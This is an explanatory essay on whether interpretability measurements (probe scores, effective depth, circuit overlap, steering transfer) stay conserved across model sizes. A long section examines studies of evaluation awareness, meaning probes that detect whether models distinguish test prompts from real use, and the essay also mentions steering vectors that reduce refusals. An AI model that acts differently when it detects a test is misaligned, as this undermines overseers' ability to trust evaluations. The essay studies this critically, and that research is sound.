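# Testing whether an interpretability measurement is really conserved across model sizes

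## What it means to say that an internal quantity is conserved across model sizes

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. Researchers compute numbers from a network's internals, such as how accurately a simple classifier can read a property from them, how many layers contribute substantially to the computation, or how many neurons two networks have in common. A number computed this way by a fixed procedure is called an observable. Researchers who compute the same observable in models of several sizes sometimes find that it hardly changes, or that it changes along a simple curve, and they then describe the pattern as a law, or as universal or scale-invariant.

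Claims that an observable is conserved matter because small models cost less to study, but people rely on large ones. If an observable behaves the same way at every size, work on a model with one billion parameters carries over to a model a hundred times larger. But as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out, nothing guarantees that interpretability properties seen in small models persist at the scales companies deploy. A conserved observable is one whose value, exponent or curve shape stays the same across sizes for a reason that extends to sizes nobody has measured. A coincidental regularity can look identical on a plot, but it results from the measure itself, something else that varies with size, chance or selection.

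### Layers, neurons and the tools for measuring them

Most of the models are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers for each one. This list, called the residual stream, passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, and both add their output to the list. The attention block has separate "heads" that move information from one token's position to another, while the MLP block works on each position alone. The model's width is the length of the list, and its depth is the number of layers. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular input. A neuron is a single channel of an MLP block, with one activation per token.

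The size axis is the measure of model size that a researcher plots the observable against, such as parameter count, width, depth, neuron count or training compute (the amount of arithmetic done in training). These measures do not always increase together. In Qwen2.5, a set of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters both have 28 layers, the 14-billion version has 48 and the 32-billion version has 64. A plot of these four models against depth therefore has only three distinct sizes.

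A model family, such as Qwen2.5, is a set of models of several sizes that one developer trained with a shared recipe. Even two models of the same size and recipe differ if their training starts from different random numbers, known as the seed. The difference between seeds is therefore a natural baseline for judging the difference between sizes.

Many of the observables come from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high score means that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

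Networks appear to represent more features, or properties of the input, than they have dimensions, by letting the features' directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it makes many neurons respond to several unrelated things. To deal with this, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Other researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of a model's heads, neurons or other components that together carry out one task. They then count the components or ask where in the network they lie.

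### How to read a log-log plot

Much of the evidence consists of points on a plot with two logarithmic axes. Equal distances on each axis represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A power law, y = c·x^a, becomes a straight line on such a plot, because taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log c + a·log x. The exponent a is the slope of the line, and c sets its height.

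In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, for example, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes to tell true factual statements from false ones in the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with a million labelled examples for each model. The probe's error, measured as 1 − AUROC, falls from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest. When error is plotted against model size on log-log axes, the seven points lie close to a line with slope −0.22. Doubling the model's size therefore multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.6, whatever the starting size.

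### Three kinds of claim

The simplest claim is that a value stays constant. Write O(N) for the observable in a model at position N on the size axis. The claim is that there is a number c such that

|O(N) − c| ≤ δ for every N,

where δ is the equivalence margin, the largest drift that would still count as constant. A researcher has to fix δ before seeing the data, since any set of measurements is constant under a generous enough margin.

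*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) describes effective depth as a remarkably stable fraction of total depth across sizes of Qwen2.5. Hu and colleagues compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the residual stream. In the first half of the network the two mostly point away from each other, which suggests that layers are erasing or replacing what is there. Later they point the same way, which suggests that layers are reinforcing it. The effective depth is the layer where this switch happens. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, it moves from layer 16 in the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model to layer 43 in the 32-billion one, but as a fraction of total depth it is 0.61, 0.64, 0.58 and 0.69 across the four sizes. They also tried a second procedure, which decodes the residual stream at each layer into a prediction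 and measures how early that prediction approaches the final one. It gives 0.79, 0.93, 0.85 and 0.95 for the same four models, and they acknowledge a mild upward trend. The stability is therefore more a property of the first procedure than of effective depth itself.

A constant may also differ from one model family to the next. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, changes late layers more than early ones. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures how steeply this change increases with depth. The slope stays between 0.179 and 0.219 in OPT models across a 53-fold range of parameter counts, but between 0.131 and 0.174 in Pythia models.

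A drift larger than δ contradicts a constant-value claim, and drifts can be very large. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, built probes to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use, and recorded the layer at which each probe worked best. In Qwen2.5, that layer is at 0.96 and 0.97 of the depth in the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models but at 0.02 and 0.03 in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, so a study of only the two smaller models would have reported a constant.

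A power law with a fixed exponent is a claim about a rate:

O(N) = c·N^a, with the same a across the whole range.

Here the value may change a great deal with model size, but the exponent a does not. A constant value is the special case a = 0. In Wu and Wei's law, for example, a is −0.22, with a standard error of 0.02. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for the number of neurons that two models share.

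Claims that a quantity is conserved differ in how much they take to be shared. Wu and Wei repeated the measurement in four more families and found a straight line in each, but with different slopes. Doubling the size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by only 0.93 in Ministral-3, which corresponds to exponents of roughly −0.40 and −0.10. They claim that the form carries over but the constants do not. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, borrowed from physics, for a different kind of curve. It counts models as one class only if they share a decay rate, though the amplitude may vary. Readers need to know which standard "universal" refers to, because an exponent measured in one family can't be applied to another if only the form is shared.

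Evidence against a fixed exponent can come from points that bend systematically away from the line, or from a larger model that misses the value predicted from the smaller ones. Wu and Wei checked for the second by fitting the law on the smallest models of a family and predicting the next size up. The prediction came within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line drawn through the last two models on a plot with only the size axis logarithmic. That is a real advantage, but 0.02 is more than a third of the error they measured at 72 billion parameters. Chaudhary and colleagues had reported that models' ability to recognise a test grows as a power law in size, typically using one or two sizes from each family. Manek tested more sizes per family and found that the best probe's AUROC did not rise steadily with size. Across six sizes of Qwen2.5, it rises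 from 0.71 to 0.79, drops to 0.69 at 7 billion parameters and partly recovers. Across three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, it falls throughout, from 0.76 to 0.59.

Some observables are whole curves, such as a profile over layers or a quantity followed through training. The claim is then that the curves have one shape:

f_N(t) = b(N)·g(t / a(N)),

where g is the same function for every size, and a(N) and b(N) are stretching factors that follow a stated rule. Plot f_N/b(N) against t/a(N) and the curves from all sizes should fall onto one another. This is curve collapse. The rule has to come first, since separate stretching factors chosen by hand for each model can make many unlike curves look alike.

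The most carefully measured case concerns the loss, a model's prediction error during training, which is not an internal quantity. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained small transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters and rescaled each loss curve as

ℓ(x, p) = [L(x·t*, p) − L₀] / [L(t*, p) − L₀].

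In this formula, p is the number of parameters, t* is the training length that uses compute best at that size, x is the fraction of training completed, and L₀ is the loss that no amount of scaling would remove. The rescaled curves nearly coincide. When the learning rate, the size of each training step, declined towards zero, the spread between sizes was smaller than the spread between seeds for much of training. When Qiu and colleagues used one learning rate for all widths instead of adjusting it to the width, the curves no longer matched, even among small models whose final losses were almost the same. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) reports the same behaviour in a full language-model family, again only with well-chosen training settings.

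The nearest example for an internal quantity comes from a toy model. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained small networks to compress n features into a narrower layer of width m and then reconstruct them. Narrow networks drop some features entirely, but above a critical width every feature gets its own direction, which overlaps with the others. The critical width depends on E, the average number of features active at once. The critical points for different values of E line up when the width is divided by E·log(n/E). A claim that rescaled curves collapse onto one another fails when the remaining gaps between them are systematic and larger than different seeds would produce.

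### Two neighbouring ideas with the same names

Physicists and some machine-learning theorists use "conserved" for a quantity that stays fixed over time. For example, a neuron may have one incoming weight w₁, one outgoing weight w₂, and an activation function that passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ doesn't change the output, because the output depends only on their product. If training moves the weights downhill on the loss in infinitely small steps, w₁ changes at a rate proportional to w₂, and w₂ at a rate proportional to w₁, with the same factor, so w₁² − w₂² keeps its starting value throughout training. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab derive three such laws from three symmetries of the loss. Depending on the symmetry, the fixed quantity is the sum of a group of parameters, the group's squared length, or the difference between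 two groups' squared lengths.

Real training breaks these laws because its steps are finite and because weight decay, a standard setting, pulls parameters towards zero. Theorists are still working out where the laws apply. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extends them to the building blocks of transformers, and *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) argues that the link between symmetry and conservation is less direct than earlier frameworks suggested. A law of this type compares one network with itself at two moments, and the value it preserves depends on the random seed. Two networks that compute the same function can have different values of w₁² − w₂², and the laws do not relate the value in a small model to the value in a large one.

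"Scale invariance" also has a technical meaning in statistical physics, where scale is the resolution at which a system is described, not the system's size. To coarse-grain a magnet, a physicist replaces blocks of neighbouring atoms with their averages, adjusts the units and writes down the rules that the averages obey. Repeating this procedure, called renormalisation, gives a series of coarser descriptions. When further coarse-graining leaves the description unchanged, the system is at a fixed point and is scale-invariant. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) instead uses "scale-invariant" to describe a bottleneck that lies at about 85% of the depth across several sizes of Mamba, a language model built without attention. This is a constant-value claim and needs the same evidence as any other claim of that kind.

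*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda based on the physical meaning of conservation. It argues that current tools, including sparse autoencoders, simplify a network without bounding what the simplification leaves out. The resolution of the description also matters, since a sparse autoencoder with a small dictionary may find one "scientist" feature where a larger dictionary finds separate features for Einstein and Turing. Greenspan and colleagues want methods that track resolution explicitly and can show that, given a particular coarse description, no disturbance in the discarded detail can move a chosen safety-relevant behaviour by more than ε. With such a bound, an auditor could rule out dangerous behaviour hidden in the discarded detail.

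Greenspan and colleagues stress that by scale they do not mean width or other settings of the network. The agenda bears on claims about model size only through the possibility that families of networks share a fixed point, as different kinds of magnets do. A shared fixed point would give the networks' coarse features a reason to survive modest changes of architecture or data. Greenspan and colleagues treat this possibility as open and see no fundamental reason why networks must behave that way.

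### From the models measured to larger ones

The inference from "the pattern held in these models" to "it will hold in larger ones" needs six premises.

1. The procedure measures the same thing at each size. If it does not, the regularity is a coincidence of labelling, in which different quantities under one name happen to give numbers that line up.
2. Neither the measure nor the architecture forces the pattern. Otherwise it is an artefact, and networks that had learned nothing would show it too.
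3. Size is what drives the pattern. Where this fails there is a confounder, something the developer changed along with size, such as the training data or the type of attention.
4. The data fix the pattern's form. With too few or too noisy points the "law" is a coincidence of fit, one of several curves that would have passed through them equally well.
5. Nobody picked the pattern because it fitted. When someone did, the coincidence is one of selection: out of many observables a few line up by luck, and those are the ones that reach print.
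6. There is a reason for the pattern to continue. Without one it may be a coincidence of range, true of the sizes measured because they all lie on one side of a change.

Premises 1 to 5 are about the models already measured, and premise 6 is about all other models. If any premise fails, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect the pattern to hold in larger models, though this doesn't show that the pattern will break.

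Recent papers show that the premises can hold or fail independently. Whether a study measures the same thing at each size depends partly on the level of description. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work in which a circuit's algorithm stays fairly consistent across model sizes while the components that implement it change. Counting matching components and comparing algorithms would then lead to opposite conclusions about the same models.

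To test whether the measure or the architecture forces a pattern, researchers use a null model, a version of the network or data that lacks the supposed cause. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) estimates the share of a layer's width that its activations actually occupy. In 76% of 58 models, this share is higher in the middle third of the layers than at the two ends. A randomly initialised Qwen2.5 model measured the same way lacks this rise in the middle, so training produces the pattern in that case.

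*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that the mean squared overlap between token directions in the output layers of real language models falls roughly as 1/width. Geometry alone produces the same trend in randomly chosen directions. The result is compatible with the paper's theory of why loss falls with model size, but the slope alone cannot show whether the directions have learned structure or are random. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the measurements support one interpretation of the output layer but do not identify what makes loss fall in the network as a whole.

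*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared circuits in six models and found that the type of attention predicted their structure better than parameter count did. Models in which groups of heads share part of their computation had circuits concentrated in one or two heads, while models of similar size without this sharing had diffuse circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that size accounts for more of the variation in circuit measurements than the frequency of the inputs does. However, size changes together with the layout of the network, its baseline performance and the redundancy of its pathways, and the paper acknowledges that five models are too few to separate these factors.

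We need a reason to expect a pattern to continue at larger sizes, because some patterns are known to stop. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) found that internal representations agree across large widths on simple image tasks, but that on harder tasks, including language modelling, differences between widths grow during training. The toy networks of Guo and colleagues give a clearer example. Their loss barely changes with width below the critical width, and falls roughly in proportion to 1/m above it. Someone who trained only the narrow networks could measure and fit a real pattern correctly and still mispredict the loss of every wide network.

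## Whether the same thing is measured in every model

Psychologists have long faced this problem when comparing groups of people. Average scores on a depression questionnaire may differ between two countries because one population is more depressed, or because the two populations understand a question about tiredness differently. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same level of depression get the same expected score in every group. A probe or a circuit count needs an equivalent property before its results can be meaningfully compared across model sizes.

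### Three levels of invariance

The standard test treats each answer as a straight-line function of the trait behind it:

y = τ + λ·η + ε

Here y is the answer to one question, η is the person's level of the trait, and ε is noise. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, an analysis of an eight-question depression scale, defines the loading λ as the direct effect of the trait on the answer. The intercept τ is the expected answer from someone with an average level of the trait. Researchers fit the equation in each group, then require more of it to match across groups at each step. If even the first step fails, the questionnaire measures different things in different groups, and researchers can't compare the scores.

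The same equation describes a linear probe if y is the probe's score and η is the strength of some property of the input, such as how much a prompt resembles a test.

| Level | In a questionnaire | For a probe in a small and a large model | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions measure the same trait | Both probes respond to the same property, rather than to a cue that accompanies it in one model | Asking whether each model encodes the property |
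| Metric | The loadings are also equal | One more unit of the property moves both scores by the same amount | Comparing the size of effects |
| Scalar | The intercepts are also equal | Inputs with equal amounts of the property get equal scores | Comparing raw scores, or using one threshold for both |

Raw probe scores generally fail at the metric level, because activations have no common unit. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the average variance per dimension within a class is about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. The AUROC avoids this difficulty because it depends only on how the probe ranks the inputs. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread σ, and the classes differ by Δη in the property, then

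AUROC = Φ(λ·Δη / (√2·σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A larger model can therefore score higher because the signal is stronger or because there is less noise. The AUROC gives no protection at the configural level, though. A probe that picks up prompt length in a small model and resemblance to a test in a large one could score 0.75 in both.

Language models can fail at that first level. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that no model of human personality acceptably fit the language models' questionnaire answers, so there was no point in testing whether loadings were equal across model families.

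### Probes and autoencoders change with width

A linear probe has one weight for each channel of the residual stream, so a probe on a wider model has more weights to fit. In d dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate d + 1 points perfectly, whatever their labels. A probe on a model of width 4,000 can therefore overfit badly if it is trained on a few hundred examples, but only slightly if it is trained on a million, as in Wu and Wei's study. Testing on new examples exposes the overfitting but doesn't make it equal across widths.

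Researchers limit overfitting with a penalty, and the penalty can change what the probe measures. Sadeghi and Becker computed probe directions as

w ∝ (Σ + r·I)⁻¹·Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, Σ describes how activations vary within a class, I is the identity matrix and r is the strength of the penalty. With a large r, the probe is simply the difference between the averages. With a small r, it discounts directions in which examples of the same class vary widely. Setting r = 1 everywhere would make it about 100 times the average variance in Llama but less than a thousandth of it in Gemma, so the two probes would come from opposite ends of the range. Sadeghi and Becker avoid this by setting r as a multiple of each model's own average variance.

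Sparse autoencoders need similar choices. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used dictionaries of 16,384 features for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The models' widths are 2,304 and 3,584, which gives 7.1 features per dimension in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, instead fixed the ratio at 8 or 32 features per dimension, so the number of features grows with width. Because larger dictionaries split broad features into narrower ones, a count of shared or active features depends on which rule sets the dictionary size. The sparsity penalty raises the same question as r, since a fixed penalty has a different effect on activations of a different typical size. A conserved feature count is more convincing if it holds under both ways of choosing the dictionary size.

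### Circuit overlap and what chance would give

Mechanistic Validity, an online set of criteria for interpretability claims, treats invariance as a precondition for saying that a mechanism generalises across architectures. Its invariance criterion (M2) has two tests. In the first, a researcher trains a classifier on the weights of GPT-2 Small and applies it to another model, such as GPT-2 Medium or Pythia-160M. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, must be higher than chance. The second test compares results across prompt templates and counts p > 0.05 as a pass.

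Both tests are easy to pass. A classifier that beats chance is picking up something the models have in common, but it may still be far less accurate in one model than in the others. The template test is also easiest to pass with few prompts, because a small sample rarely gives a significant difference.

For circuits, Mechanistic Validity's *D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer* defines

overlap = |φ(C_small) ∩ C_large| / |C_large|,

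where φ matches each component of the smaller model's circuit to a counterpart in the larger model by relative depth and role. Above 70%, the circuit counts as scale-invariant. From 40 to 70%, its core transfers, and below 30% it is scale-specific and probably an artefact of model size. The range from 30 to 40% has no label, and none of the cut-offs comes with a chance baseline.

For exact matches, if φ selects k of the larger model's N heads and the two circuits are unrelated, each head in the larger circuit has a k/N chance of being selected, so the baseline is an expected overlap of k/N. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) uses this rule for circuits made up of 5% of a model's parameters. They overlap a random circuit of the same size by 5% on average, and circuits for different datasets overlap by 13 to 18%. GPT-2 Large has 720 heads, so the baseline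 for a 20-head circuit is about 3%. An overlap of 25% would be nine times that, but the circuit would still count as an artefact under the cut-off.

Looser matching, by contrast, could let two unrelated circuits pass as scale-invariant. If a head counts as matched when the other circuit has any head in the same fifth of the network's depth, six heads placed at random have a 74% chance (1 − 0.8⁶) of including at least one in any given fifth. Matching by role as well makes the test stricter, by an amount that depends on how many heads could qualify for each role. Very large circuits also overlap by chance. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) includes a comparison, on a model with 75% of its weights at zero, in which a random baseline of matching size reached an overlap of 0.75 to 0.77.

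A fixed cut-off therefore can't replace a null distribution for the particular comparison. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) calculates one exactly for two random sets of ten heads. In 95% of cases, the sets share at most one head, which gives a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by distinct heads across both sets) of about 0.05 or less. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) adds a null model that accounts for layers, since important heads may cluster in the same part of the network without being the same heads.

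The number of components that two tasks share can change sharply from one model size to the next. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the ten most important attention heads for two tasks: working out who received something in a sentence, and naming an object's colour. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large, where 0.14 would be expected by chance, and none in GPT-2 XL. But heads that move information to the output seemed to play a part in both models, so here too, counting shared components leads to a different conclusion from describing what components do.

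The search procedure can contribute to such changes. Many heads can have exactly the same importance score, and *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* found that breaking ties at random instead of by a fixed rule sharply reduced head overlap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* split its inputs by frequency and searched for a circuit in each group. Most connections found in only one group ranked too low to be included in the circuit under a second scoring method, and the share of such connections grew with model size. Overlap between sizes could therefore fall because the search returns more replaceable connections in larger models.

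### When a mechanism forms and where it sits

Two models may also share one aspect of a mechanism and differ in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five aspects: what a component does, where it sits, when it forms during training, how it interacts with other components, and which region of weight space it occupies. A claim that two models have the same circuit is incomplete unless it specifies which of these they share. Trott reports that Tigges and colleagues (2024) found that several circuits developed along fairly similar paths during training in Pythia models of different sizes.

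Trott tested timing and position on a very simple mechanism, heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one. The score for head h on a sentence of n tokens is

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A_h(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n,

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head gives from token i to the previous token. Attention shares sum to one in every model, so the score has the same unit at every size.

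Trott measured it at 16 points in the training of Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each. The strongest such head in each model emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve over training time, fitted to all sizes and seeds, explained 95% of the variation. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 for seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

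The heads' position was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and across sizes there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. The timing results held when Trott measured attention to the previous token relative to a token's attention to itself, but the position results did not. Even the timing was not strictly conserved, since larger models started slightly earlier. They also reached higher peaks, which may come partly from taking the maximum over more heads. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

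### Evaluation awareness and the moving layer

The best position for a probe can vary much more, as in Manek's study of evaluation awareness. Manek was checking a power law that Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. They built a probe at each layer by subtracting the average activation on examples of ordinary use from the average on examples of testing, using a synthetic dataset of 203 entries. They then used the probes to score 400 prompts from another dataset and kept the best layer of each model. Their observable is the distance of that layer's AUROC from 0.5. This distance rose with model size across Gemma 3, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, which they took as grounds for forecasts about larger models.

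The paper shows a smoothed trend line but gives no exponent, and a rising power law could not hold indefinitely because the AUROC's distance from 0.5 can't exceed 0.5. Using this distance also discards the sign, so probes with AUROCs of 0.8 and 0.2 count as equally good, although the second ranks the prompts backwards and so has a loading of the opposite sign. The results also depended on formatting. In GPT-OSS-20B, the default chat template gave a much higher peak than two alternatives. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of the main analysis because its scores did not rise with size and peaked in different layers. They suspected contamination, because the models might have seen test material during training.

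Manek checked whether the Qwen2.5 models had been trained on the benchmark. They completed its questions no more accurately than Gemma or Llama models did, and predicted the questions less well than similar ones from the same source. This is evidence against simple memorisation, but not against wider exposure to writing about AI tests. Manek then measured every model with nearly the same probe and asked each one directly whether a prompt came from a test.

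| Model | Relative depth of best layer | AUROC at that layer | Accuracy when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
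| Gemma 2 27B | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Gemma 2 shows a weaker version of Qwen2.5's shift from late to early layers. Both Llama models peak in the middle layers, but they are too close in size to show whether the peak shifts with size. The probe score also predicts behaviour poorly. Llama 3.2 1B has the highest AUROC but performs almost at chance when asked directly, even when counting only the 60% of its answers that Manek could classify.

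Manek suggests that larger models may encode the difference more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available early on. The paper's definitions allow a simpler explanation, which is that the probe on the larger model responds to which tokens a prompt contains. Manek recorded activations at the input to each layer and numbered the layers from one, so a depth of 0.02 in the 48-layer Qwen2.5 14B is the input to the first layer. That input contains only the embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token before any processing, so a probe there can't respond to the tokens' order or context. Even if the numbering were off by one, the activations would have passed through only one layer. The probe on the 3-billion-parameter model reads activations that have passed through almost the whole network. The two probes have similar AUROCs, 0.75 and 0.79, but probably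 measure different things, which would be a failure of configural invariance.

The location of a maximum is also unstable when the curve is nearly flat. With 200 prompts in each class and an AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.024. Suppose two distant layers have true AUROCs that differ by 0.005, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9 because both are tested on the same prompts. The worse layer would then score higher about a third of the time. Such small differences do occur. Sadeghi and Becker fixed a layer at about 44% of the depth in advance and then tested ten depths in each of three models. Averaged over three concepts, their chosen layer came within 0.004 of the best one in every model.

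Manek gives only the peak layer for each model, so the peak could really have moved, or early and late layers could score almost equally. Chaudhary and colleagues also found the peak of Qwen2.5 32B at layer 2, which makes pure noise less likely for that model, although both studies used the same benchmark. Reporting every layer within one standard error of the best would help distinguish these explanations. If those layers included early ones in the 3-billion-parameter model, there would be little evidence of a shift.

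*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) still cites the original claim, that evaluation awareness grows with model size, as a reason to expect such awareness to persist. Its probes reached an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models tested, which had between 7 and 49 billion parameters. This is evidence that probes can detect a difference in models of this size, but it does not establish that the difference grows with size.

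### Different seeds use different coordinates

Researchers can test for sameness more directly by using a direction from one model in another. This fails without some translation, even when the models have the same size and training data. McCann compared nine seeds of Pythia-70m and found that the activations of one seed differ from those of another by what looks like a random rotation of the whole residual stream. The fitted rotations had an average distance of 31.99 from the identity (no rotation), compared with 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

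The rotation has little effect on a probe trained separately in each model, because the probe's direction rotates with the activations. But a tool trained on one seed can fail when applied unchanged to another. McCann applied a sparse autoencoder trained on one seed to other seeds, and from the middle layers onwards it reconstructed their activations worse than predicting their mean would have. After a single rotation, fitted on a sample of activations, it recovered 85 to 99% of the variance.

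Good reconstruction is weaker evidence of shared features than it appears. In a small test model, McCann found that an autoencoder could recover 94–98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A stricter test is whether individual features activate on the same tokens. In Pythia, the average correlation between seeds rose from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44 after rotation, so a rotation accounts for only part of the difference between them.

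McCann also tested steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Three vectors, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, disturbed the output of other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as that of the seed they came from. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but measured only how much the output changed, not whether it changed in the opposite direction. McCann recommends rotating a vector before using it in another model, but the steering results are for unrotated vectors.

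### Steering a large model with a vector from a small one

A rotation alone cannot align models of different widths, because their activations have different numbers of dimensions. Bello and colleagues trained a linear map with a constant offset to predict the activations of Gemma 2 9B from those of Gemma 2 2B, using 10 million tokens of text. They then computed steering vectors in the smaller model, mapped them, and applied them to the larger one. The mapped vector for refusal reduced refusals of harmful requests about as well as a vector computed in the larger model. This is good evidence that the map preserves something the larger model uses, although each plotted point averages only 15 responses.

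They also compared mapped and native vectors on 13 multiple-choice tasks. For each question, they measured how strongly the steered 9B model preferred one answer. The preferences under the two vectors had average correlations of 0.73 to 0.98. These correlations are hard to interpret without a control, since the same model answers the same questions both times. With no steering, the correlation would be 1, so a vector that did nothing could still score well.

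Another result from Bello and colleagues may be no better than chance. They fitted a linear map between the two models' autoencoder dictionaries and took the remaining error, about 114, as evidence that the features are linearly related. If each of the 16,384 feature directions has length one, as is usual, their combined norm is √16,384, or 128. A map with 3,584 inputs would reduce this to √(16,384 − 3,584), or about 113, even if the dictionaries were unrelated. The random matrices used for comparison gave much larger errors, but that is informative only if they had the same norm as the dictionaries.

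*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses better controls. It tests mapped vectors on concepts not used to fit the map, and compares each one with the target model's own vector, a random direction, and a vector from a map fitted to shuffled concept pairs.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) later built a vector in Qwen3-1.7B that makes the model check its mathematical reasoning less often, and mapped it to much larger models, with up to 235 billion parameters. The vector shortened answers to a set of maths questions by 30 to 35% at all four sizes. On competition problems, it also lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points. Vitenko tuned the strength of the vector separately for each model, so the similar reductions in length don't show that one unit of the direction has the same effect at every size. In psychometric terms, the experiment supports configural invariance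 but doesn't test metric invariance.

Steering and probing can also give different answers about the same pair of models. A steering vector is a change in activations, so the map from model A to model B carries it forward. A probe turns activations into a score, so B's activations have to go back to A first:

w_A · h_A ≈ w_A · (M·h_B) = (Mᵀ·w_A) · h_B,

where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations on the same text, with any constant offset left out, M maps B's activations to A's, and Mᵀ is its transpose. Sadeghi and Becker tested both kinds of transfer between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance. Steering vectors kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although only three of the 12 gave a clear result under criteria fixed in advance. The models differ in family as well as size, so the gap can't be attributed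 to size.

Successful transfer doesn't establish that two representations are the same, or even that they play the same role. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) discusses experiments that connect the first part of one network to the last part of another through a trained layer. In many cases, the combined network is accurate even when the two parts come from very different depths. Bello and colleagues likewise used layer 20 in both Gemma models, about 77% of the way through the smaller one and 48% through the larger, so their result gives little evidence about whether a concept stays at the same relative depth.

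They leave open how large a size gap a map can bridge, for example whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion. Each map also needs activations from the larger model, so a researcher can use transfer to compare existing models but not to check whether a probe will measure the same thing in a model that hasn't been trained yet.

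## Constancy produced by arithmetic or by architecture

A procedure can measure the same thing in every model and still give a constant for an uninteresting reason. The arithmetic of the analysis or the design of the network may force the pattern. In the 2000s, evolutionary biologists argued about whether arithmetic explained ratios that seemed to be the same in very different animals.

### Ratios that looked the same in every species

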